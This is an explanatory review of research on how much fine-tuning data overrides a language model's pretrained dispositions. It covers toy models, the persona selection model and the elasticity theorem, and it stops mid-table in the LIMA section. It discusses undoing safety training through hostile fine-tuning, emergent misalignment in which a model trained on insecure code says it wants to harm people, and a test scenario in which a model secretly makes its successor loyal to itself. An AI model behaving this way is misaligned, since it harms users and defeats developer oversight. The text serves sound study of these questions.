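# How much fine-tuning data it takes to override a pretrained disposition

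## What it means to override a pretrained disposition

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers train it in stages, and the first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. Pretraining leaves the model with habits as well as knowledge. The model may agree with any opinion a user states, answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one, or act like the AIs in novels and news articles. Developers then use further training, often loosely called fine-tuning, to change some of these habits, usually with a small fraction of the data used in pretraining.

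The amount of fine-tuning data needed to override a pretrained disposition matters to developers, who want to know how much it takes to make an assistant safe, and to people worried about misuse, who want to know how much it takes to undo that safety. Published figures differ by orders of magnitude, partly because researchers use different criteria for a changed behaviour and measure the data in different units.

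### The training stages

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it gives the size of every stage of the training pipeline. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), to learn whether text about AI in the training data affects how the finished model behaves. It did, and post-training weakened the effect without erasing it.

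Each model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of general web text. A token is a word or a piece of one. At every position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Midtraining then added 50 billion tokens: 25 billion from long web documents, 24 billion of higher-quality text and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has had little training as an assistant.

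Post-training in this pipeline had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Tice and colleagues trained on 2.15 million conversations twice, for a total of about 4 billion tokens. The second stage was preference training by direct preference optimization (DPO), on about 270,000 pairs of responses. Each pair holds a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and the training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Tice and colleagues did not go on to use reinforcement learning, as many companies do. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

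The models saw about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during SFT, or roughly one SFT token for every 140 earlier ones. Even that ratio overstates how much of the training data addressed any one disposition. At most 150,000 of the 2.15 million SFT conversations concerned safety, and those mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material, whereas the researchers were testing for traits such as deception and power-seeking. The 4 billion tokens also include the users' messages, because the models trained on both sides of the conversations.

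Larger open models divide their training in a similar way. The post-training recipe came from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and a further 50 or 100 billion of long documents. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings.

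Later training can also be large. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2.5, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure is for a coding model and may well include more training on documents, not just post-training. Still, results from a pipeline with 4 billion tokens of SFT and no reinforcement learning may not apply to a model with that much later training.

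### Dispositions, knowledge and ability

A disposition is what a model tends to do when several responses are open to it. Researchers who build evaluations often call this a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's propensities, or what it tends to do, from its capabilities, or what it can do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, agreeableness and the habit of answering as an expert without being one.

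A test question from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between knowledge, ability and disposition. The model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. It needs knowledge to say what "expected value" means, and ability to work out that the three offers are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. Which offer it takes, given those numbers, is a disposition, and more arithmetic practice won't necessarily change it.

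The two kinds of property also behave differently when one tries to measure them. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

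$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ (the factor $A$ scales the peak to 1). Too little risk aversion leads to recklessness, and too much leads to paralysis. Training against a disposition can therefore go too far, unlike teaching a skill. For example, a model that used to answer dangerous questions may end up refusing harmless ones.

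Tice and colleagues measured dispositions with 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad option, averaged over eight prompt layouts because base models are sensitive to layout. The researchers use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it in a role. This is one kind of pretraining prior, meaning the probabilities a model gives to different behaviours before the later training under study begins. Picking an action on a questionnaire is very different from carrying it out, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models had little ability to carry out such actions.

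A model's dispositions can't always be clearly separated from its knowledge. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained models to stop choosing the false answers on TruthfulQA, a quiz built around common misconceptions, and deliberately called the target truthfulness rather than honesty. A model may pick a false answer because it has the fact wrong. If training corrects the error, it may have taught the model the fact or changed a habit, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

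### Four things "override" can mean

Overriding a pretrained disposition can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the change is narrow, and the model behaves differently only on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. A broad change extends to prompts that do not resemble that data, and a lasting change persists after later training on something else. The most demanding sense is removal, where nobody can easily bring the old behaviour back, even by training for it.

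Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on prompts like the training data without changing it much on other prompts. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on maths questions with boxed final answers, aiming to make it box every answer. On gift advice, factual questions and technical instructions, it did so only 10.3% of the time. When they began each training response with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate on those unrelated prompts rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that did not mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, which they could not explain. The worked maths answers were the same in every case, so the number of examples cannot account for the difference. How many examples a broad change takes therefore depends on what the examples contain.

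Richer behaviours can also generalise broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5% of a reinforcement learning mix to conversations where the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The model beat a baseline with equal compute on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes.

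Whether a change lasts is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. De la Fuente and Conmy followed an alignment recipe for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with ordinary, harmless SFT. The later training could erase the new behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact, an effect known as wash-out. Tice and colleagues trained their own models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code after post-training and saw no slide back toward the pretrained behaviour. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the behaviour came from a short fine-tuning run in the first study and from pretraining plus a full round of post-training in the second. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a harsher test by training their models on bad medical advice and then checking how much good behaviour was left.

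A change to a model's behaviour can last without removing what the model learned earlier. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a secret it had memorised. Fine-tuning on background text from the same domain did not bring the secret back. Fine-tuning on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the network had been edited, compared with two steps for an unedited model. The edit had hidden the secret, since a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity) could still detect it perfectly.

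*DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge in models during pretraining. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker would need 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo the suppression as to teach medicine to a model whose pretraining data had left it out. Unlearning applied after pretraining gave almost no such protection.

Those two experiments concern knowledge. Some evidence hints that their findings carry over to dispositions, though how far is an open question. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training left a trace that made a second round of safety training much faster, even after other fine-tuning had weakened the visible behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, small models learned a set of rules and then had to drop some of them. The models stopped using the dropped rules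 quickly, but their internal representations changed slowly.

The four senses run roughly from easy to hard, but the order is not strict, and a change could be both narrow and durable. Studies of different senses do not contradict each other. One team can shift a behaviour with very little data, another can find that the old behaviour returns within a few steps, and both can be right about the same model. Their results would conflict only if they measured the same thing and still found that it took different amounts of data.

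Canale's definition of "alignment burden" makes an override easy to check. The burden is the amount of a resource that a method needs to bring a model from a starting point to a target, with all four stated. His experiment on risky dispositions, such as power-seeking, measured how many training examples a light form of fine-tuning needed to bring the released base model's rate of risky answers to 5% or lower. The model had to meet that target at two checkpoints in a row, with its score on a general knowledge test within two points of where it began. The questions used to measure risky answers were new but had the same two-choice format as the training questions, so the result is about a fairly narrow change. It also leaves open whether the change would last.

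### Units of dose

The amount of later data, or dose, can be measured in examples, tokens, training steps or arithmetic operations, and these measures are not proportional to one another. In the pipeline of Tice and colleagues, one pretraining step covered about 4.2 million tokens and one SFT step about 1 million, so SFT was 0.7% of all earlier training in tokens but nearly 3% in steps. A step's effect also depends on the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the parameters. The peak learning rate was 300 times lower in DPO than in pretraining.

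Comparisons between small and large models are where the choice of unit does the most damage. A standard approximation, which appears in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), puts the compute of a training run at

$$C \approx 6PT$$

operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens. (The same work uses it to convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of midtraining tokens.) An example of a given length therefore costs ten times as much on a model ten times as large.

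Canale fitted the number of examples needed to correct risky dispositions on the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that it falls with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.52}$. Each example costs compute in proportion to $N$. Multiplying the two gives

$$N^{-0.52} \times N = N^{0.48}$$

so the cost in compute rises. Nothing about the models has changed between the two statements. The table gives Canale's exponents for three corrections, along with what each implies for a model ten times larger. The last row is his reanalysis of data on Pythia, a family of small open models, which other researchers had trained as spam filters to withstand adversarial attacks.

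| Correction | Exponent in examples | Exponent in compute | Examples at 10 times the size | Compute at 10 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.09 times | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions (Qwen2.5) | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.3 times | 3 times |
| Attacks on spam filters (Pythia) | −0.42 | 0.60 | 0.4 times | 4 times |

The Pythia exponents do not differ by exactly one, partly because the compute there includes the search for attacks as well as the training. Every Pythia model saw the same 300 billion tokens in pretraining, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size, faster than the compute needed for the correction. As a share of pretraining compute, the correction shrank from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models are therefore easier to correct for a developer who pays people to write examples, or for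 one whose correction budget grows with pretraining compute, but harder for a group with a fixed amount of computing time.

Adaptation can also be measured in bits instead of examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure the length of the computer program needed to bring a model up to a given score. The program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. It may contain training data, a small set of new weights or just a prompt, so the measure can compare very different methods of adaptation. For some tasks, about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) were enough. Base models could also reach high scores, but getting their best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude. The tasks were mathematics, translation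 and following instructions, which are mostly abilities, so the 151-kilobyte figure is not an estimate of how much it takes to change a disposition.

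## Theories of how prior strength trades against later data

A strong disposition should take more data to override than a weak one, but "strong" can mean either that the model has seen very many examples of the old behaviour or that it gives the new behaviour a very low probability. The two often occur together, but the amounts of fine-tuning data they imply can differ by a factor of thousands.

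### Counting cases and choosing characters

Two toy models make the difference concrete. They are illustrations, and neither describes a real network.

In the counting model, the probability of a behaviour is its share of all the cases so far. Suppose the training data held 9,900 cases of behaviour A, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and 100 cases of behaviour B, correcting it. The model starts out correcting the user 1% of the time. After $n$ new cases of B, the probability of B is

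$$\frac{100 + n}{10{,}000 + n}$$

which reaches one half at $n = 9{,}800$. The cost grows in proportion to the stock of old cases. With 99,000 cases of A and 1,000 of B, the model would start at the same 1% but need 98,000 new cases. Its behaviour alone would not reveal how hard it is to change.

In the character model, pretraining has taught the network to play both a flatterer and a frank adviser, with prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the flatterer. Each new example is four times likelier to come from the adviser. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four each time, so after $n$ examples the odds in favour of the adviser are $4^n/99$. Three examples give 64 to 99, and the fourth tips the balance at 256 to 99, or about 72%. For prior odds of $R$ to 1 and a likelihood ratio of $r$, the number needed is

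$$n = \frac{\ln R}{\ln r}$$

rounded up. The cost grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, and making those odds ten times worse adds only one or two examples.

So few examples are enough only because the adviser is much more likely than the other character to produce each one. If the adviser were only 1.01 times as likely, 462 examples would be necessary. If both characters were equally likely to produce the examples, no number would be enough. Choosing between characters also can't produce a behaviour that neither shows. Switching to the adviser brings in all its other distinguishing traits, so the change is broad, whereas in the counting model only the counted behaviour changes.

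Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that actually trains these networks, neither keeps counts nor applies Bayes' rule. Take the simplest possible case, a single parameter $z$ with the probability of B equal to $\sigma(z)$. Each example of B raises $z$ by $\eta(1-\sigma(z))$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Starting from odds of $R$ to 1 against B, and treating the small steps as continuous, even odds take about

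$$n \approx \frac{\ln R + 1}{\eta}$$

examples. The table compares the three.

| Prior odds against B | Counting model, with 100 past cases of B | Character model, ratio of 4 | One-parameter gradient descent, $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 9,800 | 4 | about 56 |
| 999 to 1 | 99,800 | 5 | about 79 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 999,800 | 7 | about 102 |

In the one-parameter learner, as in the character model, the data needed to override a disposition grows with the logarithm of the starting odds. But a developer can halve that amount by doubling the learning rate, which has no equivalent in either toy model. The learner's updates also don't depend on how many cases produced the starting odds. Step-by-step updates would reproduce the counting model only if each step were smaller than the last, so that early and late cases ended up with equal weight. Developers often do lower the learning rate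 for later stages, as Tice and colleagues did, which removes some of the advantage of recent data. In real networks, prompts also share parameters, so a step on one example changes the answers to others.

### Fine-tuning as inference over characters or tasks

Several researchers think something like the character model may describe real systems. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt.

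Their best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. A model trained to slip security flaws into code may also say it wants to harm people. On their account, this is because a malicious character is more likely than a decent one to insert flaws that nobody requested. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code does not produce the broad misbehaviour. In the toy model, the request brings the likelihood ratio close to 1, since a decent character would comply too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

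In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that the theory could equally have explained the opposite result. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so flawed code should point mostly to carelessness, and the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed benign. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the training set look deliberate. The objection still has force, because the character model predicts how much data is needed only if someone fixes the prior odds and the likelihood ratio beforehand, which is hard to do for real models. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) has the same difficulty. A pretrained model has no known prior over personas, so one of the predictions of the paper's theory can't be checked directly.

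Another commenter in that discussion suggested counting the bits of evidence needed to raise a hypothesis to a given probability. Odds of 99 to 1 amount to 6.6 bits, and an example with a likelihood ratio of 4 supplies 2 bits. The commenter added that the usual fine-tuning settings give each new document more weight than a pretraining document. So even if fine-tuning is roughly Bayesian, one example doesn't necessarily count as one unit of evidence. A contributor to *What is a good mathematical framing for ‘personas’?* describes the idea that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning as "strongly suspected (but not yet proven)".

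One can get round the missing prior by building models whose prior is known. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small networks on text that five random processes had generated in equal shares. They then studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt and its parameters stay fixed. Their formula assumes that the model infers which process it is seeing. With two tasks, the odds in favour of B after $n$ examples in the prompt are

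$$\frac{\rho_B}{\rho_A}\left(\frac{P_B}{P_A}\right)^{sn}$$

where $\rho$ is the prior for each task, $P$ the probability that each task gives to an example of B, and $s$ the amount of evidence the model extracts per example. With $s = 1$ and a ratio of 4, this is the character model.

The researchers next fine-tuned the networks on one process alone and fitted the formula again. Small amounts of fine-tuning moved the prior sharply toward that process and left the networks' knowledge of the others mostly intact. The shift came abruptly, past a threshold that was higher for larger networks. In a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour than the base version, but enough harmful examples in the prompt still produced it.

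This is decent evidence that light fine-tuning mostly reweights tasks the model already knows. It is weaker evidence for a logarithmic data requirement, because the formula describes examples in a prompt and does not cover how many training examples it takes to move $\rho$. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

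Even within a prompt, evidence seems to build up more slowly than the toy model predicts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The log odds grew as $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is a fitted constant between 0 and 1, whereas Bayes' rule with independent examples would give $N$. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's answer probabilities on held-out data. If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling the log of the prior odds would quadruple the number of examples needed to overcome them. That is more examples than the character model requires, but still far fewer than counting requires.

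Some of the characters seem to exist before fine-tuning begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a chat model's internal activity that were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

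If a single choice of character governs behaviour everywhere, a persona should appear inside and outside the training topic at related rates. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the two rates often follow one consistent relation when fine-tuning updates the whole network. For an unsafe persona, however, training only early layers spread the persona to other topics more than training deeper layers did. The same examples can evidently have different effects depending on which parameters are trained, a factor that Bayes' rule does not include.

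Other results fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning selects from a fixed cast of personas. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up the characters' traits even though the stories were not direct evidence about who the Assistant is. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful data seems to have damaged the personas themselves. The models gave more extreme and erratic answers when asked to play a given role, and in Qwen3-235B the internal differences between personas were concentrated along fewer dimensions.

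### The elasticity theorem

The amount of pretraining data matters directly in a more sophisticated model related to the counting model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; ACL 2025) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than the alignment dataset.

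Their derivation treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means shorter files. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the encoded length divided by the original length. Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a tree in which every response is a path of zeros and ones, and they assume that a network of finite size can learn the tree only down to some depth, where it has $M$ leaves. A network trained on several datasets together learns the average of their trees, weighted by size. The normalized compression rate for dataset $i$ is

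$$\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i/\mathcal{D}} = \log M - \gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i}$$

Here $\log M$ is the cost of a code that treats all the leaves as equally likely, so the normalized rate is the saving over that code. A higher value therefore means a better fit. (The paper describes smaller values as better, which contradicts its own formula.)

The theorem concerns three datasets: $\mathcal{D}_1$ for pretraining, a smaller $\mathcal{D}_2$ for alignment, and a small disturbance $\mathcal{D}_3$. Let $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is large, and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is small. As the disturbance grows,

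$$\frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_2/\mathcal{D}}}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_1/\mathcal{D}}}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". Ji and colleagues conclude that a disturbance degrades the fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. In the pipeline of Tice and colleagues, $k$ would be around 140.

The factor of $k$ has a short derivation that needs very little. Write $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the probabilities of a response $x$ in the three datasets. A model trained on all of them together learns

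$$q = \frac{k p_1 + p_2 + l p_3}{k + 1 + l}$$

Apart from constants, its fit to dataset $i$ is $F_i = \sum_x p_i \log q$. Differentiating with respect to $l$, at $l = 0$, gives

$$F_i' = \sum_x \frac{p_i\, p_3}{k p_1 + p_2} - \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Now multiply $F_1'$ by $k$ and add $F_2'$. The fraction cancels, leaving $\sum_x p_3 - 1 = 0$, and so

$$F_2' = -k F_1'$$

The fit to the smaller dataset does change $k$ times as fast. But the minus sign means that one fit improves while the other gets worse, whereas the published theorem has both moving in the same direction. A model trained on the first two datasets together already strikes the best compromise between them, so a tiny disturbance can only trade one against the other. The published proof goes wrong where it replaces $kx_1 + x_2$ with $kx_1$ in the integral for the larger dataset, because the term it drops is as large as the answer. (There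 is also a smaller slip at the end, where the proof gives a limiting constant of $\alpha^2$ and its own expressions give $\alpha^2 - 1$.)

Which dataset the model fits less well after a disturbance depends on the new data. Suppose that 90% of the responses to a dangerous question in the pretraining data answer it, that 10% do in the alignment data, and that $k$ is 100. The jointly trained model answers the question about 89% of the time. If all the new responses are answers, the fit to the alignment data worsens 100 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data improves. If they are all refusals, the alignment fit improves and the pretraining fit worsens. So the theorem, with its sign corrected, captures how sensitive a small dataset is to hostile fine-tuning, but it does not show that disturbances in general push a model back toward pretraining.

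Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with stiffness proportional to dataset size, so the same force stretches the softer spring further. The comparison gets the magnitudes right, but both springs stretch, whereas the model's fits to the two datasets cannot both worsen at first order.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The proof assumes that probability is spread over the leaves of each tree according to a Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves hold much of the total, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main theoretical limitation of their work. It affects only the absolute size of the changes, not the factor of $k$, because the short derivation of that factor doesn't use it.

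Whether the disturbance is independent of the other two datasets matters more. If it is, the Pareto calculation shows the alignment fit improving slightly and the pretraining fit getting worse. When $k$ is large, the model's predictions come almost entirely from the pretraining data, and unrelated text flattens them a little, which improves the fit to the alignment data. In practice, people who want to undo safety training use data that contradict it, which are far from independent of the alignment set.

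The ratio between the two rates of change grows with $k$, but the rate for the alignment data shrinks roughly as $1/k$ in both the published and corrected expressions. The theorem alone therefore doesn't predict that alignment wears off faster in a model with more pretraining, although Ji and colleagues report that it did in their experiments.

The least realistic assumption is that the model is trained on the union of the datasets. The jointly trained model in the example still answers the dangerous question 89% of the time, so it was never aligned. In practice, post-training follows pretraining, usually includes no pretraining data, and gives recent examples far more influence than their share of the total data.

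A rough way to represent this is to replace the dataset sizes with effective weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The same algebra gives

$$F_2' = -\frac{w_1}{w_2} F_1'$$

If recency gives the alignment data nine tenths of the weight, the fit to that data changes at only one ninth the rate of the fit to the pretraining data. In the extreme case, where the model has reached the best possible fit to the alignment data, a tiny disturbance does not change that fit to first order. The effective ratio depends on learning rates, the number of steps, and whether developers mix in earlier data (replay). Dataset sizes alone don't determine it, so the theorem does not apply directly to sequential training.

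A pull toward pretraining could still exist for other reasons, and there is some evidence of one. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. Models trained on the examples with the largest gradients, those that push hardest on the parameters, ended up closer to their pretrained versions than models trained on examples with middling gradients. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the KL divergence from the pretrained version was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with middling ones. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was 0.51 and 0.68.

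The dataset sizes were identical in each comparison, so size can't explain the differences in how far the models reverted. According to Bach and colleagues, the high-gradient examples tended to be short-answer tasks that clashed with the chat models' wordy style. They also found that these examples pushed the final layer back toward its pretrained parameters more than examples with middling gradients did, but the effect was modest, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41.

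### Driving and rebound forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* leaves dataset sizes out and follows what a single SFT step does. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model's response will count as aligned, by whatever standard a judge applies, and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be the distribution of the next token among responses that turn out aligned, and $\tilde\pi^-$ the same for the rest. The model's overall distribution is then

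$$\pi = \pi^+\tilde\pi^+ + \pi^-\tilde\pi^-$$

An SFT step changes the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, by $\eta K(p - \pi)$. Here $p$ is the distribution in the training data, and $K$ is a matrix that records how strongly a step on one example affects the scores on another. The step raises what the data contain and lowers what the model already predicts. A change $\Delta z$ in the logits alters the probability of an aligned response by $\pi^+\pi^-(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top \Delta z$. Substituting the SFT step and separating the part with $p$ from the part with $\pi$ gives

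$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\pi^+\pi^-\left(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}}\right)$$

$$F_{\text{drive}} = (\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K p$$

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K \tilde\pi^+ + \pi^-(\tilde\pi^- - \tilde\pi^+)^\top K \tilde\pi^-$$

where $S$ is the alignment score, the average probability of an aligned response. These equations are for one token position. The full theorem adds up the positions and averages over prompts.

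The driving force is positive when the new data look more like the model's aligned responses than its other ones. The rebound force contains no new data at all. Its meaning is clearest when $K$ is the identity matrix and no token belongs to both groups:

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+\sum_i (\tilde\pi^+_i)^2 + \pi^-\sum_j (\tilde\pi^-_j)^2$$

The sums of squares measure how narrow each distribution is. A single fixed answer gives 1, and ten equally likely answers give 0.1. If a model is aligned 90% of the time, with ten equally likely aligned answers and ten equally likely misaligned ones, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$, a push away from alignment. If its aligned answers are all the same refusal, the force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$, about eleven times as strong. The paper therefore recommends diverse alignment data.

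With ten answers of each kind again, but only 10% alignment, the force is $+0.08$, which pushes the model toward alignment. The force depends on the model's current behaviour, and the formula has no term for the pretrained model. When the distributions are equally narrow, the force opposes whichever behaviour currently dominates. Bad behaviour should therefore be as easy to train out of a model as it was to train in, and the paper's experiments with both kinds of training agree.

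In the example, the rebound force vanishes at 50% alignment, regardless of how the model behaved after pretraining. The formula can therefore explain why a trained state is easy to leave, but a return to the exact pretrained behaviour would have to come from the new data, or from effects of pretraining on $K$ and on the two distributions. A model also does not drift without further training. If the new data match what the model already produces, then $p = \pi$ and the two forces cancel. On data unrelated to safety, the driving force is close to zero, so the rebound force acts alone.

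These equations can produce a fast fall followed by a slow one without any pull toward pretraining. Suppose someone trains the ten-answer model on its ten unaligned answers in equal proportion, so that the driving force is $-0.1$. In units of the learning rate, the change per step is $0.09 \times (-0.08 - 0.1) = -0.0162$ at 90% alignment and $0.09 \times (0.08 - 0.1) = -0.0018$ at 10% alignment, which is nine times slower. Ji and colleagues saw a rapid decline that then levelled off and interpreted it as a sign of elasticity. That pattern alone isn't enough to show elasticity, because ordinary gradient descent can also produce it by moving fastest when the new data contradict the model's predictions.

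The theory assumes that the pattern of interactions in $K$ stays roughly stable, which is plausible for a short SFT run but doubtful for a long one. It does not yet cover preference training, whose gradient takes a different form. The forces are too large to compute for a real language model, so the paper's experiments test only the direction of its predictions. If the theory is right, a model's current behaviour isn't enough to predict how much fine-tuning data it takes to override it. Two models that refuse equally often can differ in $K$ or in how narrow their refusals are, and the same hundred examples would then change their behaviour by different amounts.

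## Experiments that vary the number of fine-tuning examples

Changing a strong habit should take thousands of examples under the counting model but only a handful under the character model. The best-known experiment on this question used 1,000 examples.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, or about 750,000 tokens. They selected 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

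The fine-tuned model behaved much like a commercial assistant. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the figure was 65%. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

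Even a few dozen examples seemed to matter. The original set of 1,000 contained no conversations with several turns, and 45.2% of the model's replies in such conversations were excellent. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and retrained from the base model, that share rose to 76.1%. The original set also included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, fully or in part. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for a model trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much those examples contributed.

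A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects to the hypothesis on theoretical grounds. A base model gives some weight to dishonest characters, and a small set of good answers also fits a dishonest character who behaves well until some trigger appears. In the character model, the examples are equally likely under this character and an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they cannot separate the two. This seems right, but it applies to large datasets as much as small ones, since even a million good answers would do no better unless some of them included the trigger. The post also concedes that the hypothesis never specifies how well aligned a model has to be.

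### Style changes early and skills keep improving

LIMA's evidence came from preference judgments on open-ended prompts, which may reward an assistant's manner more than correct answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with checkable answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or more where the dataset allowed. Accuracy followed a power law,

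$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve. The table gives the fits for Llama-3-8B and what they imply for ten times as many examples. Conifer and Dolly are two training sets for following instructions, both scored on the same test.

| Task | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy with 10 times the examples |
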